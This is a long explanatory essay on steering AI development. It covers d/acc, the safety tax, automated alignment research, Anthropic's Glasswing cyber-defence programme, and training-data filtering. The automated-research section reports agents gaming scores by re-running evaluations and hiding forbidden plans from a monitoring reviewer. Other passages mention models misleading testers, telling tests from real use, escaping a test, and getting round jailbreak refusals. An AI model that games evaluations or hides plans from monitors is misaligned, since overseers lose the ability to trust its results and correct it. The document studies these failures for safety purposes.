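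Another reason speeding up is easier than slowing down is that a single organisation can start a project alone. Suppose ten organisations could each start a project, and each independently has a 20% chance of deciding to do so. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the project is dangerous, nine organisations can correctly decide against it and still fail to prevent it, a problem that Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called the "unilateralist's curse". The same arithmetic helps when the project is protective, because it can go ahead even if most funders turn it down.

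A single funder is enough to start a project on protective technology, but this helps only if the funder is right about what is protective. A misguided funder can start a supposedly defensive project that makes attacks easier.

### The price of delay and d/acc

Slowing a dangerous technology also delays its benefits. In the table, delaying the danger by two years reduces the risk by 8.6 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 100 million people, the delay saves 8.6 million lives on average. But if the same technology would have prevented more than 4.3 million deaths a year through better medicine, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. If the disaster might kill everyone, the delay would be justified even if the technology would have prevented far more deaths than that. People who agree about the benefits of AI can therefore disagree about slowing it down because they disagree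 about how bad the worst outcome is.

Developing protective technologies sooner has no such drawback, though it does use money and talent. This is one attraction of the version proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he cites the large rise in life expectancy over the past century and says he is very uneasy about slowing technology. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit will automatically lead to the right technologies. He credits cheap solar power and the recovery of the ozone layer to decades of deliberate effort.

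Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The "differential" part comes from the same idea as Bostrom's, and Buterin's main addition is the condition that protection should not concentrate power. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing surveillance technology because it would help governments enforce rules. It also argued that powerful states might have to use force against a country that refused to control self-replicating robots. Buterin thinks the central authority may itself be the danger, or may be wrong. He complains, for example, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that covid spreads through the air. He also thinks that democracies do best when defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant conflict or a protector who takes power and keeps it.

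*d/acc* (2025) describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and cheap pocket devices detect the virus. About 60% of people wear masks when their device detects it and stay home when they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak without compulsion. Not everyone has to take part, because an epidemic dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Voluntary defence would be much less reassuring against Bostrom's robots, where one unprotected place might be enough for disaster. How far d/acc can replace central control depends on whether partial protection can defeat the danger.

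Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling: if AI reaches human level in three years and superintelligence three years later, people won't have time to build all these defences, so they will also have to slow down the dangerous work. He admitted that he had offered no specific way to do this, and then suggested two ways.

One proposal is to make users legally liable for harm caused by AI, and to extend that liability to companies that build models or offer them as a service. It would also hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The owner of a badly protected data centre would then have a strong reason to improve its security, although this would also punish some victims of an attack.

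If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. Large AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies each approved their continued use every week. An approval would apply to all such chips or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own military. He considers both measures temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. They would give people time to build defences, but would be of little use if nobody did.

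### The safety tax

The danger discussed so far persists until someone provides protection. Advanced AI may also pose a risk that is concentrated in a transition, as developers move from systems they can control to systems they might not be able to control. A useful concept for thinking about this risk is the "safety tax", the extra effort needed to make an AI system safe at a given level of capability, compared with the effort needed to build it.

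Suppose that the tax is 5% for today's models, 10% for the next level, 60% for the one after that and 20% for the fourth. A company willing to accept a tax of up to 30% would build an unsafe system at the third level, even though the average tax is only about 24%. The peak matters more than the average because effort saved on an easy level helps with the hard one only if the company used it to prepare.

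The tax could peak because models become able to mislead their testers, and old methods of checking them stop working before researchers develop better ones. It might fall again once the better methods are standard, or once trustworthy AI does much of the safety research. But the numbers above are invented, and the tax could instead keep rising with capability.

If risk peaked early, while AI was still fairly weak, people could recover from mistakes and learn from them. But they would have little help from AI in solving the problem, and governments might not yet take it seriously. If it peaked later, researchers would have better tools and probably more public support, but their mistakes would be much more dangerous and competition might be fiercer. A peak would be particularly hard to deal with just as AI began to automate AI research, because developers might then pass through several levels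 of capability in the time they used to need for one.

Suppose that making third-level models safe requires 600 researcher-years of work, which can't begin until second-level models exist to study. If 200 researchers can divide the work among themselves, they need three years. Developers reach the third level one year after the second, so the safety work finishes two years late. A two-year pause after the second level would close the gap if the safety researchers kept working. The same pause before anyone had built a second-level model would achieve nothing, because the researchers would have nothing to study. Tripling the number of researchers would also close the gap, if enough qualified people could be found.

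Developers might avoid the peak altogether by building different capabilities. Buterin wants them to build AI tools that respond regularly to their users, instead of highly autonomous agents. If autonomy is what makes the third level so hard to control, equally capable tools could have a much lower tax. But developers would have to give up work that customers want agents to do alone.

Nobody knows whether or when the safety tax will peak, so the ability to pause at short notice is more valuable than a pause on a date chosen years in advance. But developers would need tests good enough to show that safety work had fallen behind, and the models that are hardest to make safe may also be the hardest to test.

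## Which AI capabilities reduce the risks from others, and has building them first worked?

AI systems could do some of the protective work themselves. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists capabilities that might help people get through it. The paper argues that people should speed up their development instead of waiting for the market. The five most relevant here are alignment research, forecasting, cyber defence, biological surveillance, and help with negotiation and verification.

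### Five protective capabilities

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. If AI could do this research, safety methods might improve as fast as the models, which would lower the risk that developers lose control of a very capable system. Forethought thinks automation could turn a problem that people can't solve in time into one that mainly requires compute. But a method that makes models obey more reliably would also help a dictator, and an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too.

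Forecasting lowers the risk that a danger takes people by surprise. It could also calm a rivalry between two governments that disagree about how close each is to a dangerous capability, since both might accept an estimate from a forecasting system with a long public record of being right. But good forecasts would also help an attacker pick a moment when the defenders are unprepared, or help a government stop protests before they start.

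Cyber defence protects AI models as well as hospitals and banks. Strong security makes it harder for thieves to steal a company's model weights and for a rogue model to copy itself elsewhere. Forethought adds that this makes it easier for developers to agree not to race, because a developer that slows down has less reason to fear that someone will steal its model and keep developing it. But AI that finds security flaws for defenders could clearly be misused, since attackers need to find them too.

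Biological surveillance includes screening systems, which could stop people from making dangerous viruses, and monitoring systems, which could detect an outbreak while it is small enough to contain. AI could also process far more detail about each person's contacts than human contact tracers can, and give everyone tailored advice, but the police could use the same records to find out who met whom. A screening model also has to contain some information about what makes a virus dangerous, so its developers have to guard it.

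Negotiation tools help when talks fail even though both sides would gain from an agreement. Talks break down when time is short, there are many parties, or neither side wants to reveal what it would accept. An AI system could use confidential information from both sides to propose a deal without disclosing that information. Verification tools help when the parties agree but don't trust each other. An AI inspector could examine a data centre and report only whether it breaks a treaty, without revealing the owner's trade secrets.

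Forethought considers these coordination tools risky as well. A small group could use them to take and keep power. A tool that lets people make binding commitments could also let them make binding threats, which could start a race to extort others first. Humanity might bind itself permanently to a choice it later recognises as a mistake.

Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important AI application forward by decades, because companies will build valuable products soon after they become possible. The gain may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, though it could be many months or even years for those with few paying customers. When AI is improving quickly, a few months may be enough to change which of two capabilities arrives first. People can speed up an application by collecting training data, writing good tests, persuading whoever controls the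 compute to set some aside, or making it easier for institutions to adopt the tool.

Alignment research and cyber defence are the two candidates with the most evidence so far.

### Claude agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

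For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, described it in a short paper, submitted the code to a monitoring agent for approval, and then used the method to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result before they tried again. The rules forbade them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the test questions.

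The study scored a method on each test by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the study combined their scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). If it closes none of the gap on the third test, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by training the model to do well on one test.

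According to Anthropic, the agents made progress on all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best method for each behaviour also improved the result on a test that the agents had never seen. It usually also helped in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model talks to another and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, but the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents reduced all ten behaviours together.

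### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, who had two and a half years' experience on average, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The agents are probably not as good as these results suggest. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and only the best one counted. The highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average of six people. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

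In a second, more informative experiment, 30 new runs started from the researchers' ideas, while in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. Both groups ended up at about the same level. The agents apparently didn't need an experienced person to point them towards a promising method, at least for problems that already have a large literature. They mostly refined methods from that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed one published technique.

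The study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions dropped for all ten behaviours, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop for all ten suggests that the methods made the models somewhat less useful.

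In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was searching for methods that raised the Petri score, so the score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be for a method chosen another way.

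Audits can also miss serious problems. In September, after investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An agent that trains a model to pass an audit won't fix problems the audit doesn't detect.

### Will capability research come first anyway?

Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up than capability research because it is harder to measure. The August study doesn't refute this. Its agents succeeded on problems where a computer could score an attempt within minutes, and automation depends on that condition, according to the forecast. Agents that can try 150 ways of making a model less deceptive can do the same to make it better at programming. The study is good evidence that AI can do some alignment research, but it doesn't show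 that alignment research will be automated sooner than capability research.

Chen and colleagues themselves expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some bad behaviour may appear only after an agent has been working for days, so each experiment would take days too. With half an hour of training per attempt, five agents can make 150 attempts in 15 hours. If each attempt took three days, they would need 90 days.

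Other problems have no test, because they are new or were too rare in earlier models for anyone to build one. Without a test, the agents would have nothing to optimise. People would have to judge the agents' work on research that is hard to score, and they might not notice when it was wrong.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent scored the same model again to try for a luckier result, but a few agents tried to hide from the reviewer that a plan was forbidden. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to set out their plans in their written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

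The strongest argument for automated alignment research is that people can change what is easy to score. Forethought recommends building tests because a good test gives developers a target and lets an AI system practise without supervision. Chen and colleagues suggest that people write the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. If this works, a researcher who writes a reliable test for a dangerous behaviour may contribute more than one who looks for a way to fix it. People would still have to do the hardest part, which is making sure the tests measure the right thing, because models will become good at whatever the tests measure.

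### Giving defenders the first use

In cyber defence, nobody built the protective capability first, but Anthropic gave defenders the first use of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026. It promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes impressive early finds. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had repaired both before the announcement.

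By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. The company's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Open-source software did less well. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 projects and estimated that 6,202 were serious. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them.

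Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Meanwhile, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers had their own staff repairing their own code. The number of people available to make repairs evidently mattered more than which model found the flaws.

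This makes Anthropic's spending look lopsided, since the free use of its model was worth 25 times its donations to open-source groups. Partners could use the model to write patches as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to check each patch and make sure it doesn't break anything.

The October figures were much larger. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that over 9,300 patches had come out and that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times as large.

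The patching rate gives a rough estimate of how long a head start defenders need. If each of the 9,300 patches fixed a different serious flaw, defenders working at the same rate would take about 21 months from the launch to fix all 33,000, even if they found no more. The real time could be shorter, since one patch can fix several flaws and the partners may get faster. It could also be longer, because some patches surely fixed minor flaws.

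### A dispute over the results

The harshest outside assessment comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the public ledger of Anthropic's open-source findings. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous two months the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

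Parts of this critique rest on misreadings. VulnCheck misreads about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck also thinks it odd that the "true positive rate" rose to 94.2% while duplicates piled up, but by Anthropic's definition this rate counts duplicates as real and covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, notes that the ledger leaves out everything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

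VulnCheck's argument has better support when it comes to open-source software. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that sends findings to maintainers who want them, without an outside firm checking each one first. By November, 34 reports to the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, were on public record. The maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. Checking a mistaken report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw, so a tool that finds more flaws can make software less safe if it also raises more false alarms.

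VulnCheck also counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this to mean that the flaws were never very dangerous. That may be right, but the number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time. Testing this would require comparing them with similar flaws that nobody had repaired.

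So giving defenders the first use has worked reasonably well for organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it, but it has achieved much less for volunteers.

### How long the head start lasted

Whether building defensive capabilities first has worked depends on whom the defenders were ahead of. Other leading companies caught up within months. By July, OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a test. On 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI released the model to the public almost at once, but without its most dangerous functions.

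The defenders' head start would end if anyone could use a similarly skilled model without safeguards, but a rival that also restricts access doesn't end it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similarly skilled models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without protection against misuse.

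Estimates for open-weight models point to a similar period. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) cites research showing that cheaper open-weight models often match expensive models in less than a year. If that holds for cyber skills, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview should appear before April 2027. By December 2026, eight months of the head start had passed, probably more than half of it. The head start looks too short for the repairs, which are estimated above to take 21 months.

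But the lag could grow. At the growth rates that *From AGI to ASI* gives, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year for a leading developer but only 4.5-fold for one with a fixed budget. If both start with the same effective compute, the developer with the fixed budget needs 3.2 years to reach the level the leader reaches in two, and eight years to reach the level the leader reaches in five. In practice, open-weight developers have stayed close to the leaders partly because they raise their budgets and learn from the leaders' outputs.

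Fogelson and colleagues show mathematically that whether the gap closes also depends on how one measures it. Suppose the best model finds 99% of the flaws in a program and a cheap one finds 90%. Some years later, the figures are 99.9% and 99%. The gap has shrunk from nine percentage points to less than one, but the cheap model still misses ten times as many flaws. The cheap model eventually almost catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage, but the best model can stay ahead forever on many measures without a maximum, such as the length of the task a model can complete.

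For a program that no longer changes, the percentage is probably the right measure, and this favours defenders who repair the vulnerabilities they find. If they have used the best model to find and repair nearly all of them, an attacker with a cheaper model will find little. But the cheaper model is good enough for the attacker if the defenders have found every vulnerability and repaired only a tenth of them.

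### Attack and defence

Several findings by Bengio and colleagues explain why it is hard to predict whether AI would help defenders more than attackers if both had it. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, but much of the evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses. AI models' abilities are "jagged", so a model may do a hard task well and fail at an easier one that an attack or a repair also requires. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test before release may not reveal everything a model can do.

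Small differences in defenders' success can have large effects. Suppose an attacker finds 20 flaws at random in a company's software, any one of which is enough to break in unless the company has repaired it. If the company has repaired 90% of its flaws, the chance that at least one of the 20 is unrepaired is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it has repaired 99%, the chance is 18%. A company that has repaired only half its flaws may therefore benefit little from repairing more until it has repaired nearly all of them.

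This calculation assumes that the flaws the attacker finds are independent of the ones the defenders repair. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the company will already have repaired the ones its attacker is most likely to discover. A modest repair effort using a model similar to the attacker's could then protect the company well. If the models find different flaws, repairing first protects it much less. There is no good public data on how much the flaws found by different models overlap.

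Chan and colleagues point out that people's responses to a new technology may not speed up along with the technology. A model can find a software flaw in minutes, but a hospital has to test an update before installing it on machines that keep patients alive, and attackers can use the flaw until the update is installed.

Defenders see new software before attackers do, an advantage attackers can't copy. Many Glasswing partners now run the model on their code before release, so some flaws never reach the public. Software developed this way could become much harder to attack than anything in use today. This won't help owners of old devices whose manufacturers have stopped issuing updates, however early a flaw is found.

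## Can a developer build one capability without building another?

Anthropic needed Project Glasswing because a model it had trained to program had also learned to break into computers. Choosing which capabilities are developed would be much easier if developers could build the skills they want without also building the ones they fear. Models built in the usual way provide little evidence that they can, but researchers have had better results when they deliberately tried to separate two capabilities.

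### Good at one thing, good at everything

A model that beats its rivals at coding will usually beat them at mathematics too. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

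Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged five to fifteen, because older children are taller and know more words, but the correlation is much weaker among ten-year-olds. In the same way, Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, while models released close together might rank differently from one benchmark to another. A developer choosing what to teach its next model would learn more from comparing models released close together, but there is less data for that comparison.

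Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether scores on safety tests also rise with general capability. If they do, a company can train a bigger model, get higher "safety" scores, and advertise the result as safety research.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied more. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. A model's capability score is

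capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If no models tie, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

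where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

The table gives some of their results. A higher score means a safer model on every benchmark except calibration, where they compared accuracy with calibration directly.

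| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
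| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. On others, more capable models did worse because they flattered users more and knew more about dangerous biology. General progress therefore doesn't reliably make models safer, and it increases some dangers.

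But Ren and colleagues studied models that developers had built in the usual way. Their correlations don't show that capabilities which usually arrive together have to, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't mean that people have to get shorter to lose weight.

### Uneven models and narrow ones

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used newer models and harder tests. It also found a single factor on which every benchmark had a positive weight, but it explained only about half of the variation. The two figures are hard to compare because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study of language models that found three and another that found one.

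Epoch describes two worlds that would produce such a factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything a model does, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but steering which capabilities get developed would be nearly hopeless in the deep world and fairly easy in the contingent one.

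Besides the general factor, Epoch found a weaker pattern in which some models did relatively well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly on video and very hard mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude, and the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. Epoch suspects that Anthropic had focused on coding agents, and that this alone did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The pattern was only slightly stronger than random data would produce, so Epoch treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world.

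It gives more weight to the companies' spending. They invest heavily in practice tasks for particular industries, which would be odd if practice at programming also made a model good at accounting. If developers have to pay for each skill separately, they can choose to leave one out. Claude Opus 5 was poor at writing exploits after Anthropic left out cyber training, which is consistent with this view, though the model's size may also explain the result. But a company with enough money can pay for every skill its customers want, and the leading companies have been doing so.

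Narrow systems separate capabilities far more completely. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It can't write an email or a software exploit, because its developers trained it on proteins for that one purpose. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Studies of how capabilities correlate rarely include such systems, because most of the tests can't be run on them.

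A narrow system needs a well-defined task and plenty of suitable data. Predicting how a virus will mutate may meet both conditions, so developers might build that protective capability without a general model. Negotiating a treaty or doing alignment research probably requires broad knowledge, so developers have to start with a general model and try to leave out the capabilities they don't want.

### A model that never learned

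The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is to remove the relevant material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether they could learn everything else without learning dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

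To build the filter, the researchers had another AI model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. In one version of the filter, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

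O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP, the benchmark in the last row of the table above. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

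So the link between general capability and dangerous knowledge, which was very strong across ordinary models, broke when somebody removed the relevant documents.

The filtered models were also fairly resistant to relearning what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers point out that this is still not much training, and that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They think good data would be harder to get, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

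The experiment has limits. Even the unfiltered model got only about half of the standard WMDP questions right, so there was not much knowledge to remove. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models still did not reliably avoid toxic or harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency can come from almost anywhere in the data.

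Their explanation matters for choosing which capabilities to develop because many worrying capabilities are skills rather than facts. Anthropic probably couldn't have kept Mythos Preview from finding software flaws by removing a few manuals from its training data.

### Better filters, and how far to trust them

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got a much smaller effect the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on other tests did not fall significantly.

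The team could have made the filter stricter, but that would mainly have weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology. The difference in strictness may explain much of the difference between the two results, since O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much. Harmful text is also hard to recognise. The classifier that did best on Anthropic's trial documents made the result worse when the team added it as a second check on real documents.

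Developers can lose less useful text by removing smaller pieces of it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents, so even a few words can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford therefore hid individual tokens instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

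The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams, and one filtered model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Compared with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model scored slightly worse on biology and the same on other subjects.

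Filtering worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging. But 1.8 billion parameters is tiny compared with frontier models, and the trend may not continue. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need wider filters. Larger models might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones, as a good biologist could.

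In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. They removed medical documents from ordinary training, but after every 50 steps they used some of those documents for a step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly the length of one book, to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model trained with both methods needed 2.09 million tokens, or about twenty books.

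A company or a government could easily obtain twenty books, which amount to about 0.01% of the model's training data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that a small amount of further training undid every method they tried.

Glarou and Jaggi's figure for filtering looks far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model, and a model may achieve much of that by picking up the vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions. The experiments also differed in subject matter and model size. Researchers have not yet agreed on a measure of durability, so a claim that a filter is "tamper-resistant" means little without details of how it was tested.

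Developers also differ in how they filter training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed sexual content and personal data before training, but left filtering for particular harms to future work.

### Ignorance, refusal and locked doors

A model that doesn't help with a dangerous request may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse. It may also be a model that would help if a filter didn't block the request. Users may see little difference between these cases, but the protection lasts longer in some than in others.

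| Method | What happens to the capability | While the developer keeps the weights | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model never learns most of it | Lasts, but the model can still use information it is given | The most durable, though further training can restore the knowledge |
| Unlearning (suppressing knowledge after training) | It mostly remains, in a suppressed form | Helps, especially alongside other safeguards | Weak |
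| Training the model to refuse | It remains | Usually works, but some prompts get round it | Weak |
| Limiting access | It remains | Works as long as the developer maintains it, with some failures | None |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites work that compares refusal training to a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safeguards added after training have mostly failed within a few hundred steps of further training, and often within a few dozen. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering lasted about 13 times as long as a leading unlearning method.

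Limiting access is the most flexible of the four approaches, because a developer can change the rules in an afternoon or give different users different permissions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with cyber capabilities. But anyone who steals the model's weights gets all of its capabilities.

Developers can combine these methods. A model can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get answers that draw on the database, while other users could not. This would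 work only while the company kept control of both the model and the database.

### When safety research makes models more capable

People who want to build only protective capabilities also have trouble separating them from others. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the ways safety research speeds up capability development.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method to make AI do what people want when nobody can write the goal down precisely. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT.

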